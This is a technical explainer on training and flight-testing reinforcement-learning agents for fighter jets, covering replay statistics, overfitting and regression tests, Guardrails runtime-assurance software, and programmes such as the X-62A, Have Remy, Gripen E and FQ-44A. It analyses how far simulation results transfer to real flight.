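The formula follows from how much an average varies by chance. If single results have variance σ², the average of *k* replays of one sortie has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, and averaging over *m* independent sorties divides this by *m*. An average of *n* independent fights has variance σ²/*n*. The effective number is the *n* that makes these two variances equal.

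Ten sorties with 1,000 replays each produce 10,000 simulated fights. If *r* is 0.1, they count as 10,000 / 100.9, or about 99 independent trials. More replays of the same ten sorties cannot raise that number above *m*/*r*, which is 100.

| Replays of each of ten sorties | Effective number if *r* = 0.1 | Effective number if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 53 | 18 |
| 100 | 92 | 20 |
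| 1,000 | 99 | 20 |

If the agent wins half of the 10,000 fights, a naive calculation gives a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. With 99 effective trials, the margin is about 10 points. Flying ten more sorties would help much more than adding replays, since 20 sorties with only 100 replays each give about 183 effective trials.

Engineers can estimate *r* by comparing how much results differ between sorties with how much they differ among replays of the same sortie, though ten sorties give only a rough estimate. The formula also assumes that the sorties are a fair sample of the fights the agent will face. It does not account for simulator faults that affect every replay, and the agent may learn to exploit these faults.

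The formula is about estimating average performance and is only a guide to learning. An agent can keep learning from a sortie after further replays stop improving the estimate, because it can try a different action each time. It may not discover that an early turn works until the thousandth replay, and it will still have learned this under only one sortie's conditions.

### Overfitting to a few memorable sorties

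Engineers have good reason to replay a narrow loss more often than a routine win. But if a few fights make up most of the training, the agent may overfit, learning what works at those particular altitudes and angles instead of a general skill. This can happen even with thousands of variations if they all stay close to the same fight.

Cilan and colleagues saw a mild form of it. They usually started training at 4,000 feet, and sideways manoeuvres such as the barrel roll became distorted when the agent started at another height. Loops were less affected, because an agent learning them passes through many heights. When the team trained at 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 feet, the agent learned to fly at all three, but training took longer.

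Pope and colleagues added random noise to the starting positions that resembled earlier contest rounds, to avoid overfitting. An agent trained with this noise won 95 more fights than it lost out of 300, compared with 63 more for an earlier agent with the same manoeuvring policies. The two agents also processed their recent history differently, so the noise may explain only part of the improvement.

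Engineers can also limit how often the agent trains on any one fight. Pope and colleagues' agent trained against 30 opponents as well as copies of itself. The program chose difficult opponents more often, but never used any one opponent in more than 11.7 per cent of the fights. A similar cap on each recorded sortie would keep one famous defeat from dominating the training.

None of these remedies will reveal overfitting if variations of the same sortie appear in both training and testing. The agent may then score well because it has practised almost the same fight. When Dantas and colleagues tuned their networks, they put all the frames from a recording in either the training data or the validation data. Engineers should do the same with all the replays of a sortie.

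### Forgetting older skills

Training on new fights changes the same numbers in the network that produce the agent's older skills. An agent that trains on missile evasion for a week may therefore get worse at gunnery. The simplest remedy is to keep including ordinary scenarios and old opponents in the training. Pope and colleagues gave every opponent, even the easiest, at least 0.2 per cent of the fights.

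*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ends its training with a similar mixture. Its agents first face simple opponents, then copies of themselves, and finally opponents drawn at random from the policies of the previous stage. The paper reports that this last stage improved the agents further.

The best evidence for returning to old situations comes from Mehra and colleagues' maze experiment. When they fixed the weights of the starting points at the outset, the agent learned fastest at first but later became worse at handling unfamiliar starts. This did not happen when the weights kept changing with the agent's results. Another method, which moved the starting point steadily back towards the beginning of the maze and could not return to places the agent had forgotten, also produced a less robust policy.

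An algorithm that stores transitions can keep learning from earlier fights for as long as they remain in the store. Pope and colleagues' store held 5 million transitions, about 28 hours of flight at 50 decisions a second. Pierron and Lahire describe prioritised replay, which draws more often on transitions whose outcome the network predicted badly. This speeds up learning, but the agent may rarely revisit skills it has mastered. Proximal policy optimisation keeps no such store, so the program has to run the old scenarios again.

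Engineers can protect a skill more firmly by freezing the network that contains it. Pope and colleagues trained their manoeuvring policies separately and froze them before training the top-level policy. A team could add a missile-evasion policy to such an agent without changing its gunnery policy, although the top-level policy could still become worse at choosing when to use each one.

The program should keep the best policy so far as well as the latest, so the team can go back to it if forgetting happens anyway. But the policy with the best average may still have lost a particular skill, so engineers also need separate scores for different kinds of fight. Pope and colleagues tracked results against each opponent, and when one opponent caused many crashes at the minimum altitude, they knew the agent needed better low-altitude tactics.

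## Putting the updated agent back in the aircraft

A retrained agent may win more simulated fights than the one it replaces and still be unfit to fly. Before take-off, engineers need to know that it has kept its old skills, that it runs properly on the aircraft's own computers and that a bad command can't endanger the jet. The engineers on Have Remy updated their agents within hours, which leaves little time for manual checks.

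### Why a small fix can change distant behaviour

Suppose an agent closes too fast on an opponent it is chasing and overshoots. In an invented policy with one adjustable number, *w*, the throttle setting in per cent is

throttle = 100 − *w* × closing speed

with the closing speed in metres per second. At first *w* is 0.1, so an agent closing at 100 metres per second holds 90 per cent throttle. Retraining raises *w* to 0.2, the throttle drops to 80 per cent and the agent stops overshooting. But in a head-on pass the two jets may close at 500 metres per second. There the same change cuts the throttle from 50 per cent to zero, and the agent begins its next turn short of speed. If the retraining included no head-on passes, nothing in it penalised this side effect.

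A real policy has far more numbers and inputs, so it can learn to treat the two situations differently, but only if the training includes both. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces, which may also keep it off brown terrain it could cross. The example concerns systems that keep learning while in use, but retraining between flights can go wrong in the same way.

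Correcting the simulator has even wider effects. If engineers reduce the simulated lift by 5 per cent after a sortie, every training fight changes, including the ones the agent already flew well. The previous agent's test scores also stop being a fair baseline because they came from the uncorrected simulator, so engineers have to run both the previous and updated agents again in the corrected one.

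### Testing the old skills again

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something an earlier version could do. For a combat agent, the tests could include ordinary fights, fights that earlier versions lost, dives close to the minimum height and sensor failures. Engineers would save the held-out flights for a final check.

Small losses of skill are hard to see in win rates. If the old agent wins 900 of 1,000 fights and the new one wins 880 of a different 1,000, a gap that large would appear by chance about 15 per cent of the time even if the agents were equally good. The engineers can detect a loss more reliably by testing both agents on the same 1,000 starting positions and random seeds. If the new agent loses 30 fights that the old one won and wins 10 that the old one lost, the totals are still 900 and 880, but equally good agents would split those 40 changed results so unevenly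 only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The engineers can also replay the 30 new losses and look for something they have in common.

Win rates also don't show changes in fights that both agents win. To find those, engineers can feed the two agents the same recorded inputs and list the moments when their commands differ most. A pilot can then judge whether each difference is an improvement.

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires tests of any software change made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. It calls for automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. It also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. The rules on later changes mainly concern weapons in or near service, and an experimental jet such as the X-62A is at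 a much earlier stage.

### From fast simulation to the runway

An agent that passes these tests moves on to more realistic ones. Shield AI, which supplied agents for the X-62A, set pass marks for live flight. An agent had to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of offensive fights and die in fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones. Shield AI also measured how smoothly the agent flew and how accurately it aimed. The company does not say which opponents counted towards the pass marks, and 90 per cent is easy to reach against weak opponents.

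The fullest official description of the later stages covers VENOM, the programme that converts ordinary F-16s for AI control. King reports in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that its agents first fought one-on-one in simulators running faster than real time, then two against two. Test engineers could run one scenario 1,000 times, study the agent's decisions and recommend changes to its developers. The scenarios were invented because the modified jets had not yet flown. The next step was to check that the agent could communicate with the aircraft's systems. Engineers would then use an F-16 flight simulator to confirm that no command from the agent could take the jet outside its flight envelope. The last step was to test the agent on the ground in a modified F-16.

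| Stage | What is real | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | The agent's software | Lost skills, poor tactics |
| Detailed simulation | The agent's software | Tricks that work only in a simplified model |
| Flight computer connected to a simulator | The computer and its connections | Late commands, wrong units, missing data |
| Ground tests in the aircraft | The whole jet, standing still | Wiring faults, a switch that fails to return control |
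| Flight | The jet in the air, sometimes the opponent | Errors in the simulator itself |

The later stages allow far fewer tests. At the speed of Sun and Tan's faster simulator, a thousand ten-minute fights take about 96 minutes on one copy and less than five minutes on 21 copies. A flight computer has to run in real time, so the same fights would take it a week. Engineers who want to fly again the next day can therefore test only a few dozen cases on it, preferably those where the timing of a command matters most.

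The X-62A shortens this sequence because it serves as its own ground simulator. Chris Cotting, research director at the Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense that he could walk out to the aircraft, change the software and try it there. On 9 December 2022, two agents flew in the jet less than two hours apart.

VENOM's first pass took much longer because the aircraft had new equipment as well as new software. According to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, the team spent months testing engines and systems on the ground. In June 2026 pilots flew the modified jets to check that they still worked safely, and an agent took control in July. A later agent should not need all of this again if the equipment stays the same.

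### Starting with mild manoeuvres

A retrained agent should begin with simple test points and work up to harder ones. It might hold a heading, make a gentle turn and then a hard one, and fight a simulated opponent before meeting a real jet. After each point, engineers compare the flight with the simulator's prediction and continue only if the difference is within a tolerance they chose beforehand. On the X-62A, the crew can load several patterns before the flight and select one at a time. The ACE teams built up to their dogfights in the same way.

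Increasing the load gradually is a better test of the aircraft than of the agent. The load on a jet usually grows steadily as a turn tightens, so a sluggish response at 3 g is a warning about 6 g. But a learned policy can change its command abruptly, for example when an opponent crosses from the left side of the nose to the right. Ten smooth turns with no opponent are weak evidence of how the agent will behave when that happens. The flight tests therefore need to increase tactical difficulty gradually, as well as load.

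### Keeping the agent apart from the flight controls

Cotting said that the X-62A's systems for hosting agents and imitating other aircraft are "completely independent" of the jet's own flight-control system, so the jet can fall back on its ordinary controls when an agent breaks a limit. Before any agent flew, the team made test flights to confirm that the new equipment had not affected this separation. Engineers can therefore replace an agent overnight without changing the software that keeps an unstable aircraft under control.

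The Department of Defense guidebook calls the general method code isolation. Developers separate safety-critical software from the rest, test every change to the critical part thoroughly, and test other changes more lightly. Separating the software takes time and money at the start, and the method works fully only if the system is modular.

Kohler, writing for the Air Force, reports that the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across ACE's 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. That figure doesn't count retrainings, which change the numbers inside a neural network. Developers usually store those numbers as data, so an agent can learn a new tactic without anyone changing a line of code. Kohler also doesn't break down the total between the agents, the interface and the limits around them. Outsiders therefore can't use the figure to estimate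 how fast the agents learned.

The last safeguard is the safety pilot. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but we can't calculate a failure rate without the number of dogfights.

The VENOM kit gives the pilot of a standard F-16 a similar safeguard, a switch between human and AI control. The kit connects an agent to the jet's flight controls and mission systems, including its sensors. The modification also adds an automatic throttle so that the agent can control thrust. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the first jet with the kit flew about two years after the modifications began. DARPA describes the core software as unchanged, so a pilot who takes back control should get a familiar F-16.

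### Guardrails and the limits on a command

A pilot can't check every command, so engineers also use runtime assurance, software that monitors an agent in flight and intervenes when it approaches a limit. The guidebook describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the agent. The wrapper works with any agent that sends commands in the right form, so engineers don't have to redesign it after each retraining.

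Guardrails, the safety software tested on the X-62A in September 2024, is an example. It expresses each limit as a function *h* of the aircraft's state *x*, and the aircraft is within the limit while

*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

For a minimum altitude, *h* is the jet's height above that floor. A control barrier function keeps *h* from becoming negative by restricting how fast it can fall. The usual condition is

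d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. With α at 0.1 per second, a jet 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 100 feet above the floor it may descend at only 10, and at the floor it may not descend at all.

A diving jet can't change its rate of descent instantly, so it also needs room to pull out. Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet began a backup manoeuvre at that moment. In these tests the manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The smallest safety margin along the predicted path, *h*_I, determines how much control the software takes:

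command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β*h*_I)

The constant β sets how early the software intervenes, and λ stays at 1 if the margin falls below zero. In an invented example, β is 0.005 per foot, the pilot pushes the nose down, requesting 0.5 g, and the backup manoeuvre requires 1.5 g. With a margin of 1,000 feet, λ is below 0.01 and the command is almost exactly what the pilot requested. At 200 feet, λ is 0.37 and the command is 0.87 g. At 20 feet, the command is 1.4 g, so the jet pulls up even though the pilot is pushing the nose down.

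*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports that the system completed all 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew the jet and was told to try to break the limits. The tests started with load alone, then added altitude and a geofence (a boundary on the map), and ended with all three together. Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and on the right side of the boundary in the tests with a geofence. The load briefly went past its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. The software only capped the load requested, and the real jet's response was more complicated than the simple delay the software modeled.

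That overshoot is a small sim-to-real gap inside the safety system. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft, a point mass flying without wind. The paper relies on earlier results with robots to argue that the guarantee carries over to the real aircraft. The jet also bobbed gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control shifted back and forth between him and the software.

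An AI agent might cause more of this, since it can change its commands many times a second. Near a limit, the aircraft would also respond differently from the simulated one the agent trained in, unless the engineers put the same safety software into the simulator. The September 2024 flights tested neither possibility.

### Safe flying and good tactics

The Guardrails flights did not test separation from other aircraft. To add it, the developers would need to include the distance to the other jet in *h* and design an evasive backup manoeuvre. Shield AI says the rules for stopping a fight in the X-62A dogfights included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft. If the 1,200 miles per hour that Kohler reports was the closing speed, two jets on a collision course would cover 1,000 feet in less than 0.6 seconds. A safety pilot therefore has to judge where the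 jets are heading and act well before they are 1,000 feet apart.

Limits on altitude, load and separation protect the aircraft and the people in it, but an agent can obey them all and still fly straight and level in front of an opponent's guns. Improving its tactics requires changing the agent itself. On early X-62A flights, pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed too aggressively for a gun shot, and they suggested a rule linking its closing speed to its distance from the target. The engineers built the rule into training, and the company says the agent's precision and safety improved in the next tests. A separation limit might have broken off the most dangerous approaches, but it would not have made the agent's attacks steadier.

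## What flight tests show about transfer from simulation

Since December 2022, agents trained in simulators have flown the X-62A, Swedish Gripen fighters and uncrewed American combat jets. In each case the developers reported that the software flew the aircraft largely as they had hoped, so behaviour learned in a simulator can carry over to a real fighter. It is much less clear how much performance is lost in the transfer. Measuring the loss would require scoring the same agent from the same starting positions in both the simulator and the air, and no programme appears to have published both scores.

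### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA held a contest between eight teams whose agents flew simulated F-16s. DARPA reports that the winning agent then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot, also flying in a simulator. The runner-up, built by Pope and colleagues, won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

The agents had far better information than a human pilot gets. The simulator gave each agent its own position, speed, attitude, fuel load and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, all without sensor noise. It also supplied the opponent's remaining health, a score with no equivalent in a real aircraft. A human pilot has to judge an opponent's turn by eye and loses sight of the other aircraft when it moves behind the pilot.

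The gun was simplified too, and never fired a round. An opponent inside the narrow cone ahead of the agent's nose lost health every second at a rate of

(3000 − *d*) / 2500

where *d* is the distance in feet. At 1,000 feet the rate was 0.8 and at 2,500 feet it was 0.2. The agent only had to keep its nose on the target, without allowing for the time a bullet takes to arrive. Software that knows exactly where the target is and can correct its aim 50 times a second should be very good at this.

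The 5–0 result is impressive machine learning, but it provides no evidence about transfer, because the agents trained and fought in the same simulated aircraft.

### Real jet, simulated opponents

DARPA had planned to try the agents on small-scale aircraft next, but went straight to the X-62A instead. Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, said this saved a year or more. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents for the ACE flights. The 12 flights that ACE shared with the Air Force Research Laboratory took place on 1–16 December 2022, according to The Aviationist. The agents flew many test points on each ACE sortie, with varied starting conditions and several kinds of simulated adversary.

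A computer simulated the adversaries and weapons both in training and in flight, so the tests were a good way to study the aircraft's share of the sim-to-real gap. If an engagement went differently in the air than in simulation, and chance could not explain it, the cause had to be the jet, the weather or the equipment connecting the agent to the controls.

Hefron reported differences between simulation and flight, but DARPA has not published their size. Even if it did, the figure might understate the gap an agent would face in an ordinary fighter, because the X-62A imitates a simulated F-16.

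### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the ACE team replaced the simulated adversary with an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Defense One (2024) reports that the agent flew both offensive and defensive set-ups, with two pilots aboard the X-62A for safety. DARPA says the demonstrations continued in 2024.

Officials withheld the ratio of wins to losses, citing national security. Col. James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that the agents "performed well in general", according to Breaking Defense. Hefron said that gaps remained between simulated and real tests. By then the team had made all 21 of its flights and changed the software many times, so a few quick corrections evidently could not remove the gaps, though they may have narrowed a great deal.

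The missing score would be hard to interpret without a comparable result from simulation. Suppose the agent won six of ten fights against the F-16. If it also won about 60 per cent of simulated fights against a pilot of the same skill, it lost little or nothing in the move to the aircraft, but if it won 95 per cent of them, the simulation results greatly overstated how well it would perform in real flight. To make this comparison, engineers would need a simulated opponent that fights like the F-16's pilot, and they would have to show that it does.

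The safety record that Kohler reports also doesn't indicate the score, because an agent can lose every fight without ever forcing the crew to step in.

### Have Remy

Have Remy, a missile-evasion project that Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School ran in 2025, has the fullest public account of any transfer experiment on a fighter. It tested whether what agents learned in simplified, randomised simulations would carry over to the X-62A.

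The students defined the missile-evasion scenario, and Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents for it and chose the best in increasingly detailed simulations. Aerospace America reports that for the last simulated stage, students sat in the simulator's cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. The students had therefore seen how each agent normally behaved before it flew.

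At least five agents flew on about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent then reacted to a simulated missile until the aircraft escaped, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back control and either set up another run or landed. Each run was short, so a flight could include many. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight.

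The agents mostly did what the crews expected. They rolled the jet upside down and pulled, or weaved from side to side. But Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents sometimes did things a fighter pilot wouldn't recognise as a standard way to evade a missile.

James Wang, the flight test engineer, was in the front seat for one of these. A pilot who wants to turn left normally banks left and pulls back on the stick, which presses the crew into their seats. This agent instead banked right, so that the jet's belly faced left and downwards, and pushed the stick forward, which drove the jet in that direction. The crew felt negative g and floated up out of their seats as the jet turned left and dived.

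The manoeuvre was unexpected, but it was not necessarily a failure of transfer. The agent may also have flown it in the simulator, in a run that none of the students watched. If it did, the behaviour transferred intact and the surprise came from the training. Pilots avoid negative g because people tolerate it poorly, but an agent has no reason to avoid it unless its reward includes a penalty. Alternatively, something in the real aircraft, such as a slightly late response to a roll command, may have led the agent to make a choice it would not have made in simulation.

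Engineers could find out with agent playback. Lockheed Martin's account of recreating the agents' in-flight behaviour in simulation does not mention this turn.

Wang, Wu and Matthew Beard, a manager at Lockheed Martin, said the project tested whether the training method could transfer agents from simulation to real flight, and that it did. They said the project did not judge the agents on whether they avoided every missile, because in some scenarios no aircraft could have escaped. All three had worked on the project, and neither the company nor the magazine gives a threshold for success.

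Better evidence of transfer probably exists. The students gave feedback on new monitoring software that assesses how closely an agent's performance in the aircraft matches its performance in simulation. The software's readings would measure transfer directly, but Lockheed Martin, which describes the transfer as "robust", has not released them.

It is also hard to tell which versions of the agents produced the 100 test points. Engineers could update the agents within hours, but The Aviationist points out that the order of flying and retraining is unclear from the company's release. All the test points for one agent can be counted together if that agent stayed the same throughout. But a later trade report suggests that engineers changed the agents overnight, in which case a success on the last day is weak evidence about the version that flew on the first day.

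### Intercepts with a real sensor

In the flights described so far, agents faced either simulated threats or, in the 2023 dogfights, a real jet at close range. The X-62A intercepts that Lockheed Martin announced in August 2026 tested transfer to real sensor data as well as to real flight dynamics. An infrared sensor called the Legion Pod tracked a real T-38, and the agent used the sensor's data to steer into an intercept position. The X-62A made 27 intercepts over eight flights, after three months of integration and ground testing.

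Tracking data from a real sensor contains noise, delays and occasional gaps. An agent that had learned to rely on perfect positions might swing the aircraft's nose every time the estimated position jumped. The agents on these flights evidently handled these flaws well enough to reach the T-38, which nobody could have inferred from the AlphaDogfight result.

However, an intercept is easier than a fight because it ends once the aircraft is in position. Lockheed Martin reports how many intercepts the agents flew, but not how many they attempted, how accurate they were, or how the same intercepts went in simulation.

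### Two families of agents on the Gripen E

In the best-known tests outside the United States, Centaur, an agent from the German defence company Helsing, flew on Saab's Gripen E over the Baltic Sea. Helsing (2025) gives the dates as 28 May and 3 June 2025. Donald (2025), in *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials*, counts three flights in that period, but Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E*, puts all three on 28 May.

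Centaur learned by self-play. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, estimated that the agent gained the equivalent of 50 years of a pilot's flying in a few hours of computing. Serious integration work began in April, and the agent flew eight weeks later. In the air, it manoeuvred the jet in engagements beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. The pilot could take back control at any time.

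In the last and most demanding flight, Centaur used live sensor data to track a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distance, the speed and the angle between the aircraft. They also tested the agent without help from command and control, so it relied more on its own aircraft's sensors. Varying the set-ups guards against an agent that has in effect memorised one engagement.

These flights are valuable evidence because of the aircraft used. Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, told reporters that the jet was a standard Gripen E with the latest software, not an experimental aircraft. The X-62A can reduce the sim-to-real gap by imitating a model, but Centaur had to fly the Gripen as it was. But combat beyond visual range depends less on precise flying than a dogfight does. A small error in the simulated turn rate that would ruin a gun attack may hardly matter when the opponent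 is tens of kilometres away.

Bordes said that Centaur already offers "human-level capabilities" for controlling an aircraft in complex missions. Neither company appears to have published a score to support this, and Donald wrote that Saab was still evaluating the results. Donald also calls the Gripen D a target, while Felstead writes that it acted as an adversary. A win rate would show whether an agent trained through self-play can beat someone who fights differently, but only if the Gripen's pilot was free to fight back rather than following an agreed path. Driving policies trained through self-play have had difficulty with others who behave differently from them.

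Saab has since flown agents of its own. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that the company developed them in-house for a variety of air combat tasks. According to Halldale, they gain millions of hours of experience in simulation. Saab says that real flights have validated their ability to fight beyond visual range, but outsiders cannot check this claim because the company does not give the number of flights, the results or the standard it used.

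Still, two separately developed families of agents have now flown the same standard fighter in the same kind of combat, so it is less likely that Centaur's flights succeeded only because of something peculiar to Helsing's training.

### Two uncrewed jets flying together

Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, has flown several uncrewed aircraft. In December 2025 it flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A jets together over a test range off California, having first flown that type in August (Shield AI, 2026). Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports the software's first flight on Anduril's YFQ-44A. The aircraft is part of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters.

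On 26 October 2026 Hivemind flew two of these jets, now called FQ-44A, in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that they carried out coordinated manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range while an operator on the ground gave general instructions. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that this was the first time such aircraft had flown these tactics as a group.

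When jets fly in pairs, the simulator can also be wrong about the radio link between them. Each jet relies on information about the other, so a delay in the link can disturb the formation even if both handle exactly as simulated. The successful flight is evidence that the software could tolerate that day's delays. But it was a single event, and Shield AI appears not to have said how much of the behaviour came from a learned policy rather than rules that engineers wrote. Written rules can also fail to transfer, but their success would not be evidence for reinforcement learning.

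Todd Wesley, a vice president at Shield AI, said the joint development process was approaching the point where the Air Force could fly, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. His remark appears in Lenta.ru's *Ведомые БПЛА ВВС США выполнили совместные маневры воздушного боя* (2026), which cites Defense News.

### What a few flights can prove

Suppose that all 27 of the X-62A's intercepts succeeded, that there were no other attempts and that each was independent of the rest. This is the most favourable reading of Lockheed Martin's figures. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

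(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is 27, *p* is about 10.5 per cent, so an agent that fails one intercept in ten could plausibly have produced a perfect record.

| Independent attempts, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The row for five attempts applies to the AlphaDogfight score. An agent that would lose nearly half its fights against the same pilot could, with luck, win five out of five.

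Unreported failures would considerably raise the estimated failure rate. If the 27 intercepts were the successes among 30 attempts, the observed failure rate would be 10 per cent and the upper bound about 24 per cent.

The attempts were probably not independent either. Intercepts on one flight shared the weather, the sensor and perhaps the version of the agent. The correction used earlier for replays of one sortie also applies here. If the correlation between intercepts on the same flight is 0.5, the 27 intercepts over eight flights count as about 12 independent attempts, which raises the upper bound to about 22 per cent. If all the intercepts on a flight always succeeded or failed together, there would be only eight independent results and the bound would be 31 per cent.

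Have Remy's larger total doesn't solve this problem, because it is spread across at least five agents. If one of them flew 20 of the test points and succeeded on all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 14 per cent. All these bounds also apply only to conditions like those tested. Twenty-seven intercepts of a T-38 can't set a limit on how often the agent would fail against a different aircraft that was trying to escape.

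Small samples are much better at revealing large problems than small ones. If an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time in simulation succeeds only half the time in the air, it has about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in all of its first five attempts there. The flights so far are therefore good evidence against a complete collapse of learned behaviour in the aircraft. One negative-g turn was also enough to show that an agent could make such a turn.

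Programmes could also learn more from the same flights by measuring how far each one differed from its simulated version, instead of only counting successes. Imagine that the X-62A took an average of four seconds longer than predicted to reach its intercept position, and that the differences had a standard deviation of five seconds. Over 27 independent intercepts, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average is

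2.06 × 5 / √27 ≈ 2 seconds

so the true average delay probably lies between two and six seconds. That would be a clear sign of a gap, even if every intercept succeeded. Every programme that logs its flights could produce such figures, and publishing the differences in seconds or degrees would reveal less about tactics than a record of wins.

### Whether replay made the difference

None of these programmes appears to have published a comparison between agents retrained with replay and agents trained without it. Their tests do show that an agent can make a successful first flight without replays of its own earlier flights, as the ACE agents of December 2022 and Centaur did. Their simulators may have drawn on years of data from human pilots, but the loop of flying, replaying and retraining had not yet begun, so any benefit from it would be additional.

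Have Remy comes closest to testing whether replay improves an AI pilot, because the engineers recreated flights in simulation and updated the agents. But even a clear improvement from one flight to the next would not show that replay caused it. An updated agent has also had more training, and engineers may have fixed an ordinary programming error at the same time. Results can also change because the crew gets better at setting up the runs or because the weather is different.

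The humanoid robot study described earlier compared policies on a real machine, with and without a correction learned from recorded movements. No equivalent result has been published for a combat aircraft.

A fair test would use one set of flight logs and several copies of one agent, each given the same amount of further training. Some copies would train on ordinary fights and others on variations of the recorded flights, with each group split between the original simulator and the corrected one. This would separate two benefits that replay usually combines. If the corrected simulator produces better agents even when they train on ordinary fights, the correction is valuable by itself. If training on the recorded flights improves the agents further, practising on real engagements is also valuable.

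The engineers would have to train several agents with each of the four methods, starting from different random seeds. Otherwise they might credit a method for one agent that did well by chance. They would also have to fix programming errors in all the copies, and nobody could change an agent once the flights began.

The X-62A is well suited to the flying part. As in Have Remy, the crew could carry several agents on the tablet and run them against the same simulated missile on the same flight. Two agents would take turns starting from the same altitude and speed, in random order because the jet gets lighter as it burns fuel. The crew should not know which agent is flying, and the starting situations should not come from the training logs.

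Such an experiment need not be very large if replay has a large effect. Suppose it makes the simplest comparison, between agents with the full replay treatment and agents with none, and replay raises the rate of successful evasion from 70 to 85 per cent. Suppose also that only the replay agent escapes in 22 per cent of the paired runs, and only the other agent escapes in 7 per cent. By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 99 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the 5 per cent significance level. That is 198 test points, or about 12 flights at Have Remy's rate.

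Detecting an improvement of only five percentage points would take far more runs and flights. If the replay agent alone escaped in 12 per cent of the pairs and the other agent alone in 7 per cent, the test would need nearly 600 pairs and about 70 flights. That is more than three times as many flights as ACE made between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers looking for an effect that small would do better to compare how far the missile missed on each run, since both agents can escape but by very different margins.

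## How simulator errors mislead the agent

An agent that trains on replayed flights also learns the simulator's errors. Small errors can add up during a fight, and training favours manoeuvres that exploit them. Flight data can correct the simulator, but mainly in the conditions that earlier agents flew in. Simulated results can therefore improve for months without the agent getting any better at real flight.

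### Small errors that add up

Pope and colleagues ran identical networks with identical inputs on different types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about 0.000001. At 50 commands a second, the differences compounded and the simulated F-16 quickly drifted off its original path, so the agent lost some fights it would otherwise have won. The team solved the problem by training the policies on numbers cut off after a few decimal places.

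A result called the simulation lemma limits how much damage such errors can do. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version as

|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here *V* is a policy's expected total reward in the real world, and *V̂* is its expected total reward in the simulator. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. γ is the discount factor, the multiplier that shrinks a reward for each step of delay (0.99 in the AlphaDogfight agent's training). ε_R is the largest error in the simulated reward at any step. ε_T is the largest error in predicting the next situation, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of all possible next situations.

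Suppose γ is 0.99, the rewards are correct and ε_T is 0.01, so the simulator puts at most half a per cent of the probability in the wrong place at each step. The bound is then

0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5

The largest possible total reward is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, and this small error could make the simulator's estimate wrong by about half that amount. With a γ of 0.9, the same error could make the estimate wrong by at most 4.5 per cent of the largest total possible at that γ. When the agent looks further ahead, errors have more steps in which to occur, and each error can affect more of the later reward.

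Lobel and Parr show that the original bound is too pessimistic because it counts the same probability as misplaced over and over. If ε_T is 0.05, it allows an error of 247.5 in a total that can't exceed 100. Their tighter bound is

1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which gives 33.1 in the first case and 71.2 in the second. No smaller bound can hold for every problem. They prove this with an example in which each simulator error sends the agent into a state where it never earns anything again.

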